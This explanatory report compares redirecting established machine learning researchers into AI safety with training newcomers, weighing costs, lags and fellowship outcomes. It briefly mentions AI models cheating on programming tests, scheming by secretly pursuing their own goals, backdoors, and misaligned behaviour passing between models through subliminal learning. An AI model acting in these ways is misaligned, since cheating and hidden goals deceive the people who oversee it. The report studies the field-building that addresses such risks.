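# Redirecting established machine learning researchers into AI safety or training new ones

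## What the choice is between

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Funders who want more of it can encourage established researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, to switch to safety from their current subjects. These researchers include professors, senior research scientists and research leads. Funders can instead support the training of students and career changers who have no research record yet.

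Both routes draw largely on the same money. A foundation can spend a grant on workshops, visits and research funding for professors who have never worked on safety, or on training places for newcomers. Few people make this decision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, who hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Probably well over half of the philanthropic money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so its preference for one route can shape the field.

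In this report, an established researcher is someone with an independent publication record in machine learning. Redirection means shifting that person's research towards safety, which can range from one project to a new career. A training route is a way for a newcomer to become a safety researcher, such as a course, a fellowship or a doctorate.

### What counts as safety research

Most technical safety research is experimental. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes teams that work directly with current models, look for misbehavior and try out remedies. Some researchers work on interpretability, which means explaining in human terms what goes on inside a model. Others test models for dangerous abilities such as deception, train them to be hard to misuse, or design controls meant to prevent harm even if a model is unsafe. A smaller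 theoretical branch proves theorems about systems that nobody has built yet.

Capabilities research, by contrast, aims to make models able to do more. For example, changing a training method so that a model passes more programming tests is capabilities work, while checking whether the model cheated to pass them is safety work. Both use the same equipment and mostly the same skills, which is why people consider moving researchers from one to the other.

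Safety research and capabilities research overlap, though. Better methods for learning from human feedback appear on 80,000 Hours' list of safety approaches, but they also make a model more useful to paying customers. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours warns that people on their way into safety may spend time in jobs that advance capabilities, and that experts disagree about how much harm this does. A funder therefore has to judge a project mainly by what it would change rather than by its topic.

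People also disagree about how broadly to define AI safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of 210 AI safety tests, counts any effort to reduce immediate or long-term harm from AI, including work on fairness, privacy and ethics. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* limits the term to work on catastrophic risk, but includes policy work as well as technical research. Under the broad definition, many machine learning researchers already do safety research, so there are fewer left to redirect. The debate about recruitment is mostly about safety work in the narrow sense.

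Even on the narrow definition, some academics already work close to AI safety. 80,000 Hours points to university research on interpretability, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model during training), much of which is relevant to catastrophic risk but isn't labelled as safety work. A professor in one of these areas would need to change their research only slightly to move into safety. But some of what looks to a funder like redirection in these areas will be existing work with a new label.

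### How far an established researcher can move

The smallest step an established researcher can take into AI safety is to write one paper. A researcher who studies image recognition, for example, spends some months applying a familiar method to a safety problem, then returns to their usual research. Nothing else in the laboratory changes, and the paper may not lead to anything further.

A larger step is to give safety a share of the laboratory's work. The professor assigns one or two doctoral students to the subject or accepts a grant for it, and the commitment lasts as long as the doctorates or the grant, usually several years. Counting only the professor's own hours may understate the value of this step, because the students do much of the research and are trained in the process. The two routes overlap here, since the same grant redirects a professor and pays for newcomers.

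A professor on sabbatical works on AI safety full time, typically for a semester or an academic year. In a full move, which has no set end date, the researcher takes a job at a safety organisation or on a company's safety team, or stays at the university and switches the whole laboratory to AI safety.

Few existing programmes cater for any of this. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, offers visiting fellowships of three to six months, about the length of a short sabbatical, but only to people who already work full-time on AI safety. Entry-level programmes are a poor fit too. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that it is unreasonable to ask someone with an established career to resign, take a large pay cut and join a three-month programme with no assured job at the end.

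The proposal's alternative is to choose people by their track record, invite them to a short workshop, give transition grants to those who want to switch, and then match them with advisers or co-founders. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers used competition results to pick champion debaters and invited them directly. The main targets are managers and communications specialists, with mathematicians and physicists also mentioned. The assumption is that a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach an experienced person enough about AI safety. That may be true for someone who will run an organisation's operations, but it is much less obviously true for a researcher who has to tell a good safety problem from a bad one.

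### The training routes and how long they take

Newcomers have a more standard set of options. The shortest is an introductory course. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* takes about 30 hours, over either six days or six weeks. Participants read, write and join small online discussions. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is a reading group that meets weekly for eight weeks, with no work between meetings. These courses teach the problems and vocabulary but are not enough to make someone a researcher, and people who lack the engineering skills often add a full-time bootcamp of about five weeks.

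The next step is a fellowship, a mentored research programme that usually lasts a few months. Many people now enter the field this way. One of the best-known fellowships is MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), which pairs fellows with researchers at AI companies and safety organisations. Its autumn 2026 programme runs for ten weeks and its winter 2027 programme for twelve. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and more than 80% of those who apply get it, according to MATS. A fellow who takes the extension spends roughly nine to fifteen months in training overall. Constellation's Astra Fellowship lasts five months.

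80,000 Hours estimates that a doctorate takes four to six years, and applicants may first need a year or two as a research assistant to get the publications and references that good programmes expect. A doctorate is still the usual preparation for research leads, who propose projects and set a team's direction, but engineers and other contributors often don't have one.

The length of a route is a poor guide to when useful work begins. Doctoral students can publish good safety research well before they graduate, and 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally able people move over from other quantitative fields in less than a year. But a twelve-week fellowship is seldom the whole route, since many fellows have taken a course before it and need an extension, a job or a doctorate after it.

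### The size of the field

No reliable census of people working on AI safety exists for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found none in April and used an estimate from 2023 instead. Qureshi (2026) gives the best recent figure in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, estimating that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Qureshi also cites a 2025 count of 1,100 and explains why it is probably too low.

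The two numbers measure different things. The 1,100 are full-time workers at identifiable AI safety organisations, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Those organisations include some university research groups, but the count misses academics who work on safety without calling it that and people who split their time between safety and other subjects. Qureshi's few thousand covers anyone whose work centres on these risks, regardless of employer, but it is a judgement unsupported by a published list.

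The number of safety staff at AI companies depends heavily on how they are counted. The 2025 count included about 85 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gave a total of roughly 373, about 200 of them at OpenAI, out of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. The summary adds that this total rests on no stated definition of safety work. Counts can also be too high. The 2025 count includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre for the study of AI, but a member of the centre's staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the governance of advanced AI.

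The academics missing from the figure of 1,100 matter most for the choice between the two routes. Some of them have already redirected part of their work to safety, so a funder who starts from that figure will underestimate how much safety research universities do. The field's growth is easier to establish than its size. 80,000 Hours reports a few dozen full-time workers in 2017, and *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) put the number at about 400. An existential risk here is a threat of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of control over the future.

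On any of these counts, the field is small compared with the profession it might recruit from. *Whose Safety?* (2026) collected the papers that the main AI conferences accepted over six years. NeurIPS, the largest, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, when ICML and ICLR together accepted about 7,000 more. The number of papers doesn't directly give the number of researchers, because most papers have several authors, many of them students, and productive researchers appear on several papers. But the roughly 12,000 papers accepted in 2025 must still involve thousands of established researchers, compared with perhaps 600 full-time technical safety researchers on the narrow count.

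### The four quantities

The comparison turns on the chance of success, the lag, the quality and relevance of the work, and the cost. As a rough formula, the expected return on a sum of money is

p × q × (T − L) ÷ c

where p is the chance that a person the programme approaches or admits ends up doing safety research, q is the value of a year of that research, T is the number of years in which it can still make a difference, L is the lag and c is the cost per person. The formula treats every year as equally valuable and assumes that nobody leaves the field, both of which are false, but it shows how the quantities trade against each other. A programme that succeeds with one person in twenty can still beat one that succeeds with half, if the one person does far better work or starts far sooner.

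Any estimate of the chance of success has to count the failures. An estimate for outreach has to include every professor who received an invitation, and an estimate for a fellowship has to include every fellow who later went to work on something else.

The lag is the time between recruiting someone and that person's first useful safety research. An established researcher already knows how to run a project, but has grants and student supervision to finish. How much a long lag matters depends on timelines, which are estimates of when AI will match or surpass human experts at most tasks, including AI research. Qureshi thinks this is plausible within a decade, while some researchers expect it to take several decades. Analysts express the loss from waiting as a research discount rate, which is how much less a year of research is worth if it starts a year later.

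Quality and relevance are the hardest to measure. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures them in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of an average research scientist's work on adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them), done now and at peak productivity. An established researcher might produce several QARYs in a year, but a paper's expected impact falls as its subject moves further from its author's earlier work, an effect called the pivot penalty. For newcomers, much depends on supervision capacity, the number of juniors the available senior researchers can guide well.

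The cost of a fellowship is easy to state. MATS pays $6,400 a month and allows technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing, so a twelve-week place costs as much as $62,000 before housing, meals, travel and staff. Astra pays $8,400 a month and provides about $15,000 a month for research expenses, which comes to about $117,000 over five months. There are no such listed prices for professors. Their switching cost is the money, time and lost output involved in moving a scientist to a different subject, and the scientist bears part of it.

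A programme should be judged by its counterfactual effect, which is what its participants do minus what they would have done anyway. 80,000 Hours uses BlueDot as an example. Nearly 1,000 people who have taken its courses now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses raised each person's chance of joining the field by ten percentage points, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of about 100 careers. The ten points are an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual increase. If it were two points, the total would be 20 careers. Similarly, a grant to a professor who was about to start a safety project anyway adds very little to the field, however eminent the professor is.

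## The case for redirecting established researchers

### Skills and track records

Advocates of redirection usually start with the skills that established machine learning researchers already have. These researchers can design an experiment, train a model, notice an unfair comparison and finish a paper, and most technical safety research consists of this work. They lack knowledge of the safety problems, but Colbourn (2023), in *Recruit the World's Best for AGI Alignment*, argues that this takes little time to acquire, at least in alignment, the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment has no settled theory yet, so an outsider doesn't have decades of literature to catch up on. That was truer when Colbourn wrote it, in 2021 and 2022. *Whose Safety?* found that safety research at the main conferences grew more than thirtyfold in six years.

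*Reshaping the AI Industry* passes on a suggestion that neuroscientists could take up interpretability without much retraining. If so, machine learning researchers should need even less. But people with valuable skills often keep working on the same subject when they change employers. Colbourn notes that Huawei hired four winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and all four continued to work on topics close to their earlier research.

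Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did much of the earliest work on alignment, doubts that brilliance in other fields carries over to alignment. Colbourn quotes him arguing that people who excel where anyone can quickly check a result may do badly where good and bad work look alike, and that their funders can't tell the difference either. This objection applies most to alignment theory. By contrast, a researcher who measures how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards soon sees whether a defence works, though not whether it will still work on a much more capable model.

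Recruiters can also judge established researchers by their papers, rather than betting on promise as they must with students, so they can draw up a list and send invitations. Colbourn proposes an extreme version of this, offering $5 million each for a year's work on alignment, but only to prize-winning scientists and others whom leading alignment researchers would choose for a dream team. Candidates would start with a two-week retreat and could treat the year as a sabbatical, and their universities might get an endowment for letting them go. One such offer would cost as much as about 80 twelve-week MATS places, even if every fellow used the full computing allowance.

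Colbourn admits that past achievement is a flawed guide, since luck plays a part, famous people get credit more easily, and the very best in one field are seldom the very best in another (Michael Jordan never became a top baseball player). Colbourn replies that inviting people with great records still works better than inviting people without them. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that one year of a celebrated mathematician's time is worth more than the 18 years of fellows' time that 80 places add up to. Nobody agreed to run the scheme. When publishing it in March 2023, Colbourn already considered a worldwide halt to the development of human-level AI more urgent.

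### A route for people in mid-career

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* applies the same logic with a more ordinary budget. It argues that fellowships require too much of people with careers and salaries. Fellowships also depend on people applying, as do BlueDot's career transition grants, which fund a change that somebody has already decided to make. Few successful professionals will decide to switch on their own after coming across a video about AI risk, so the proposal recommends that recruiters approach them first.

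The proposal's example is Praxis, the event for champion debaters. The debaters received some reading in advance, including the scenario *AI 2027*, then spent two days in talks and discussions with people from the field. The organisers are now helping those who were interested apply for jobs and programmes. For future workshops, the proposal recommends covering many kinds of risk, from loss of control to AI-assisted bioweapons, because people worry about different dangers. It also recommends leaving out the field's internal disputes. The aim is for participants to go home wanting to join the field. A transition grant then pays for the move and, perhaps more importantly, shows a hesitant person that someone will back them.

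Much of this is about jobs outside research, since the proposal names communications, operations and management as the roles AI safety most needs to fill. It gives no figures on how many debaters have changed careers.

Readers who commented on it doubted that a weekend is enough. Someone in operations might learn the basics and pick up the rest at work, but most people need more guidance before they can see a problem the way others in the field do. Commenters also defended the obstacles to joining. People who accept a pay cut and an uncertain future to join are probably committed, and organisers who remove every obstacle may not know whom they are letting in.

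Obstacles select people partly by their circumstances rather than their commitment. A commenter conceded that family obligations can stop a committed person, and savings can help an uncommitted one get through. Commitment still matters for professors, because one who came mainly for the grant can return to their old subject when the money runs out. Asking for a demanding research plan would test a professor's interest without favoring those with more savings.

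### Students, money and standing

A professor who moves into AI safety can bring a whole laboratory, while a newcomer adds one person and needs a supervisor. According to the 2023 interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger had seven doctoral students as an assistant professor at Cambridge and encouraged them to lead their own research. He already worked on safety, but if a mainstream professor with a group of that size changed subject, several safety projects could start at once, and more could follow with each new intake of students. The university would also keep paying the professor's salary, so a safety funder would not have to.

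These extra resources have limits. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer magazine article on the field's isolation from academia, US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research. A redirected professor may therefore end up depending on the same philanthropists as everyone else in the field. University laboratories also cannot train models that rival the leading companies' best, which in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips to train.

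Students can also influence what their professors study. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academia has no shortage of students interested in safety. In 2024 Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had pushed some academics who study language processing into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal computations in detail. If so, paying for students who want to work on safety may be a cheap way to redirect their professors.

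The value of an established researcher's standing is harder to measure. Until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", as Krueger put it to Transformer, and Saphra compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. A respected colleague who takes the subject seriously makes it safer for others to follow. Krueger thinks this matters because technical work alone probably won't make advanced AI safe. People may have to agree not to build or deploy certain systems, and such an agreement would need wide support in universities and beyond. A professor who came to share this view could help without ever writing a safety paper, but that contribution would not appear in a count of research years.

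### Criticism from outside the field

Much safety research now takes place outside universities, at AI companies and at nonprofits that have more money and move faster. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes what the field lost in this shift. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and reinvent existing methods. Researchers and funders work in the same few buildings in a few cities, where a handful of ideas can come to dominate.

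Transformer also cites a paper on research into scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compares this research to attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, when scientists hoping for a result read too much into what they saw. It adds that a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers reporting scheming.

Established outsiders could correct some of this. They know the older literature, and their reputations don't depend on agreeing with anyone in AI safety. In the post *Publish or perish*, Krueger urged safety researchers to write for academic venues. One commenter objected that preparing conference papers could cut the useful output of some projects by half or more. Another, who writes for both academic and safety audiences, replied that peer review can reveal that work which feels like progress has been done before or has gaps in its argument.

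Peer review takes about three months even at the fastest conferences, and so many overworked reviewers pass the job to ChatGPT that ICML has published a statement condemning the practice. Funders who want expert criticism could also pay professors to critique safety papers for a few days a year, which is cheaper than redirecting them. And a professor who depends on a safety foundation's grants loses some of the independence that made the criticism valuable.

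### Fewer people on capabilities

Some advocates add that moving a researcher from capabilities to safety has a second benefit, because it leaves one fewer person working on capabilities. This argument appeals most to people who expect advanced AI soon, since any delay in its arrival gives other safety researchers more time.

How much the loss matters depends on the size of the two fields. Suppose that S people work on safety and C on capabilities, and that each doubling of a field's workforce adds the same amount of progress. One extra safety researcher then adds progress in proportion to 1/S, and one fewer capabilities researcher takes it away in proportion to 1/C. If r is the share of the lost work that a replacement makes up, and a step forward in safety is worth as much as an equal step back in capabilities, the benefit of one conversion is proportional to

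1/S + (1 − r)/C

If a capabilities researcher moves to safety and nobody replaces them, their departure from capabilities work adds only 6% to the value of their arrival in safety, assuming 600 safety researchers and an illustrative 10,000 capabilities researchers. If just 1,000 people do the capabilities work that matters, and the researcher who moves is one of them, the departure adds 60%. A replacement who makes up nine-tenths of the lost work would bring that back down to 6%.

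Sceptics reply that the employer will hire someone else, which puts r close to one. That is a good assumption for an engineer at a large AI company with plenty of qualified applicants, but a worse one for somebody with rare knowledge or a research lead whose colleagues follow them out. A professor who changes subject but keeps the same post leaves no vacancy, although a grant agency may give the money that would have funded their old work to another capabilities project, and other laboratories may soon publish the same results. Companies will presumably pay most to keep the people who are hardest to replace.

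Colbourn sees a significant risk in recruiting brilliant outsiders, who may learn about AI in order to make it safe and then discover something that makes it more powerful. The risk is smaller with people who already work on capabilities.

### Putting senior researchers off

A clumsy approach could make a professor less receptive to later ones. Colbourn was wary of sharing the $5 million plan widely, fearing that an offer from someone like a lone cryptocurrency millionaire would seem like the work of a crank and damage the field's reputation. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) warns that if safety seems to require a belief in existential risk, people who reject such predictions may also resist safety measures. Both worries are plausible, but neither source shows that outreach has backfired.

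The closest thing to a test is *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a small pilot study from late 2022. It asked 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to rate introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, agreed with it and found it informative. Technical pieces by machine learning researchers did best. Joe Carlsmith's talk arguing that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk, which is popular among people already worried about that risk, came last. Participants commonly objected to philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

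The study suggested the same order to everyone, so an early piece may have affected opinions of the rest, and a reader calculated that the gap between the top two could easily be chance. More importantly, someone can dislike a talk without turning against the field, and the ratings don't measure what anyone did next. They are still a reason to choose carefully what to give professors to read, and perhaps to talk to people one at a time, as the nonprofit Arkose later did.

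However, a commenter on the study pointed out that some of the best-liked pieces stress existential risk less, so they may draw people towards topics that have little to do with it.

### New labels for old work

Researchers have long described their work in terms that suit the funder, and they can easily change the description without changing the work. Government Executive (2026) reports that a scientist at the Illinois State Water Survey still studies climate change but usually leaves the phrase out of federal grant proposals, having seen proposals that avoid it get through without trouble.

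The AI safety label is broad enough to leave plenty of room for this. Of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, only 28 (1.3%) concern catastrophic risk. The relevant share is probably higher, because a paper on interpretability can bear on catastrophic risk without mentioning it. Still, a professor can clearly publish safety papers at the top conferences without working on the problems that most worry safety funders. *We should prepare for a larger representation of academia* adds that doctoral students and their supervisors want papers in established venues, which pulls them towards near-term problems.

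Relabelled work can even score well on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took the results of dozens of models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted the single factor that explained most of the variation. They used it to give each model a general capability score, which they compared with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, while the capability tests correlated with one another at only about 68% on average. A researcher who only made models more capable could therefore report progress on alignment. Funders can guard against this by asking what a laboratory will stop doing if it gets the grant, since a real change of direction usually means dropping something.

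Evidence from other sciences suggests that grants often fail to produce lasting changes in what researchers study. In *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, the Research on Research Institute compared what Swiss and Norwegian scientists published before, during and after they held grants for specified topics. The grants didn't shift what scientists study in the longer term, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched*.

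*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* found that scientists in Sweden who applied for grants on chosen topics moved towards those topics more than similar scientists who didn't apply, but rejected applicants moved about as fast as winners. Writing an application may be enough to start a new line of work, in which case a funder could redirect many people for the price of a few grants. Or perhaps the applicants were already heading that way, and the money made no difference to their direction.

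Even when researchers really change subject, their papers may be less influential. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) therefore supports the view that funders who want more research on a topic should support the people already working on it. Perhaps only 600 people do full-time technical work on AI safety, so a funder can spend only so much on them before having to bring in new people.

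## The case for training new researchers, and what programmes have produced

### Choosing a subject early

The other source of new people is students and career changers. Someone new to research can start from the problem and then pick a supervisor and a first job to fit it, whereas a professor who moves into AI safety tends to look for a problem that suits the methods they already know. Newcomers also have no reputation in another subject to protect, so they risk little by working on a question that mainstream colleagues find strange.

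In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that scientists with celebrated results chose fields where other people could easily see how brilliant they were, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere. He imagines a world that handles AI better than ours, in which half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead. People entering a field can make that switch far more easily than people who have spent twenty years in it.

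Training programmes can also select for motivation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of Yudkowsky's list, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. He links this to a preference for the most tractable work and to little concern about the long-term future. A programme that admits people who care about the long-term future may get researchers who keep working on a hard problem.

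MATS fellows seem keen to take part. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 30% said they would have come without a stipend, and MATS had already cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after hearing from earlier alumni. But a prestigious fellowship helps a career, so ambition could explain their enthusiasm as well as worry about AI.

### What newcomers cost and what they become

Newcomers are cheap compared with experienced staff. In 2024, Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research found that a safety researcher living on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, cost about $80,000 a year, and someone retraining on one of its grants about $53,000. They put base pay for technical staff at private organisations at $200,000 to $300,000. MATS (2026) offered fellows in its autumn programme $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $30,000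 for ten weeks before housing, meals, travel and staff. A twelve-week place can cost up to roughly twice as much.

After the training, somebody has to pay for the newcomer's research. If a company or university does, the original funder gets years of work for the price of the training. If the newcomer applies to the same funder for a grant, they compete with established researchers, and Holton and Yagudin suggest that a funder short of money may do better to back the established ones.

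Holton nevertheless guesses that producing new researchers is worth more to the field than giving established ones more money, partly because a field can keep adding people, while each researcher has limited hours and can only make them so productive. That is a good reason to want a bigger field, but redirecting established machine learning researchers into AI safety also makes it bigger.

Some newcomers become leaders within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is a former MATS fellow and now mentors others. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without the programme. A professor in their fifties could also found an organisation, but would probably have fewer years left to run it.

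Fellows can also produce significant research. Fellows at Anthropic studied subliminal learning. A model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both models started from the same base model. Anthropic presumably chose one of its best examples, so this doesn't show what fellows usually produce.

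### Whether outsiders miss the hard problems

Yudkowsky thinks eminent outsiders and their funders would have trouble judging alignment research. In *AGI Ruin* he also argues that the outsiders probably don't know where the real difficulties lie or what needs doing. He thinks the ability that matters is noticing a lethal problem without having it pointed out. He can't explain where this ability comes from, but he thinks it is rare, so few people chosen for other achievements will have it. He therefore expects that paying such people $5 million each, the sum in Colbourn's plan, would not produce great alignment work.

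He makes a partial exception for very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially if they are still in their twenties. He thinks they are at least more likely than a random person to make a core contribution. He would have more hope, though still not much, if funders separated credible promises of large rewards for anyone who produces good work from advance payments to people who might produce some later.

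This supports training programmes less than it first seems to. Yudkowsky also writes that he doesn't know how to train the ability, that reading his list cannot turn anyone into a core researcher, and that a billion dollars spent on the field would produce mostly noise. Most fellows joined after someone else persuaded them, so they fail his test just as most professors do. If he is right, a funder should look for a few unusual people and expect little from either route.

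Eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team went through the list point by point in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). The only comment they published on hiring geniuses was "Not sure (what have we tried?)". That is a fair answer, since Colbourn's plan never went ahead. They disagreed more firmly with the idea that good researchers must come up with the arguments for themselves. One thought every existing research field contradicts it. A commenter on Christiano's reply made the same point with climate change, which people can help mitigate without having discovered it independently.

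Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky gives reasons to think that ordinary research skill would help. Yudkowsky judges how hard alignment is largely from his own attempts and MIRI's, but society has put very little effort into alignment, and Christiano doubts that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. He expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments on models that fail harmlessly. He also thinks that research is much easier to check than to produce in almost every domain, which would make it possible to tell whether a professor new to the field was doing anything useful.

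Christiano doesn't think outsiders alone would be enough, though. He accepts that the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, because companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment and nothing will force them to solve it in time. So the value of a redirected researcher depends a good deal on the problem, and is probably highest where experiments give quick feedback.

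### Physicists instead of students

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, agrees with Yudkowsky that most of the field works on the wrong problems, but draws a different lesson about whom to recruit. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He blames this partly on selection. In his example, two new graduates each get a few months' funding. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob takes an easier one, produces visible results and gets more funding. Over many such cases, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their work matters.

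The story casts doubt on the claim that newcomers are free to choose the most important question. They have no reputation to protect, but they have to build one, often in a few months and with a job or an extension depending on it. A tenured professor can more safely go a year without results.

Wentworth also thinks that newcomers avoid hard problems because they cannot see how to start. He attributes this to recruitment through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. In his view, these clubs bring in fairly typical science students, while the core problems need people at about the level of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience. He has tried to train people to that level and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

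Wentworth argues for recruiting experienced physicists, which is closer to redirecting researchers than to training new ones. But he does not want machine learning professors in particular, because he says a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, no longer gives people comparable general technical skill. He also wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they don't pick up its habits.

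Wentworth's evidence is mostly personal impression, including what he saw of people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Attendees had already chosen to work on such problems, so they may not be representative of physicists in general. A later reviewer of the post argued that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he calls looking under the streetlight is a sensible choice of problems that researchers can solve. MATS's 2024 survey gives the reviewer some support, since 20% of respondents had a doctorate and another 40% had a master's degree.

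### What MATS fellows go on to do

MATS has the best-known results of any safety fellowship. In 2025, it announced that 80% of alumni who finished before that year were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded safety or security start-ups that were still active. It also reported that more than 200 alumni were at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. These figures are impressive for a programme less than four years old, but MATS published them in an announcement inviting people to apply, and did not explain there how it decided what counted as safety work.

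In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (preventing harm from unsafe models), and another 29% did alignment research independently. The total of 78% is close to the later 80%, but it includes independent researchers, who may be doing excellent work or may be living on a small grant while looking for a job. Of all respondents, 68% had published alignment research, but the most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.

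A smaller group did less well at first. MATS found that 61% of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension programme were working full-time on AI safety within five months. About a third were independent researchers and 22% were doing doctorates, while only 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job by December. Some will have found jobs since, so the 61% doesn't contradict the 80%.

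### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams for a few weeks, has more useful evidence because Holton and Yagudin tried to work out what its participants would have done otherwise. They looked up the careers of 101 people who attended three online camps and received 24 responses to a survey of participants from every camp. The apparent success rate depends greatly on what one counts as success.

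| What was counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey respondents who work on AI safety, including side projects | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Tracked participants whose first AI or AI safety publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 (21%) |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Tracked participants with such a first publication who also plausibly changed career because of the camp | 8 of 101 (8%) |
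| The 4 pivotal cases as a share of all participants, if the camp changed nobody who ignored the survey | 4 of 249 (1.6%) |

Holton and Yagudin prefer the 8% figure and estimate that the camp turns 5–10% of participants into safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. They got from 21 people to eight by removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related subject. This probably excludes some real successes, such as a machine learning researcher who had never considered safety before the camp, but some of the remaining eight might have entered the field through another programme.

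AI Safety Camp was planning to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 people, or $600 to $3,000 each. Dividing that spending by the number of converts gives the assessment's headline figure of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, which leaves out the extremes of $6,000 and $60,000. At a conversion rate of 1.6%, the cost would be roughly $37,000 to $187,000. None of these figures includes the cost of any training that participants may need afterwards. In a funding appeal made when 130 people were taking part, the camp hoped to run a minimal edition for about $28,000.

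The organisers commissioned the assessment, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. One of them, Gavin Leech, called the camp pivotal in the survey. Holton, who investigated independently, had expected to find that nearly everyone was heading for AI safety anyway and was surprised by the number of clear exceptions, including Fabien Roger, who went on to the safety organisation Redwood Research. The assessment did not try to measure research quality, so it can't show how a convert compares with an established researcher.

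### Why the percentages overstate the effect

At AI Safety Camp, 71% of survey respondents worked on safety, but Holton and Yagudin credit the camp with converting only 5–10% of participants. MATS is longer and more intensive, so its counterfactual effect may well be larger, but nobody has made the same calculation for it. The 80% figure therefore shows where fellows ended up but gives very little indication of how many are there because of MATS.

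The first problem is that alumni with good news are probably more willing to answer surveys. Among those who answered MATS's 2024 survey, 78% worked on alignment, but the share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others did, to 90%, if all of them did. An unsigned analysis of the 123 responses to MATS's 2025 alumni survey treats them as an upper bound because of this likely bias. The 80% may rest on better data, because MATS said after the 2024 survey that it was also looking up where every alumnus worked.

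Selection is a larger problem, and complete data would not remove it. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. The type of reference most closely linked to success came from people at AI safety organisations. Applicants with such references already have contacts in the field, and many would probably have entered it without the programme.

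Alumni can only estimate what would have happened without MATS. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, a figure that combines people who thought this likely with people who thought it only possible. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents to the 2025 survey mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger CV or a reference may help one good candidate get a job that another good candidate would have taken, which benefits the field less than a real improvement in someone's research.

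Founders create new jobs instead of competing for existing ones, so the 10% who started organisations may be more important than the 80%. However, some of these founders would have started something without a fellowship.

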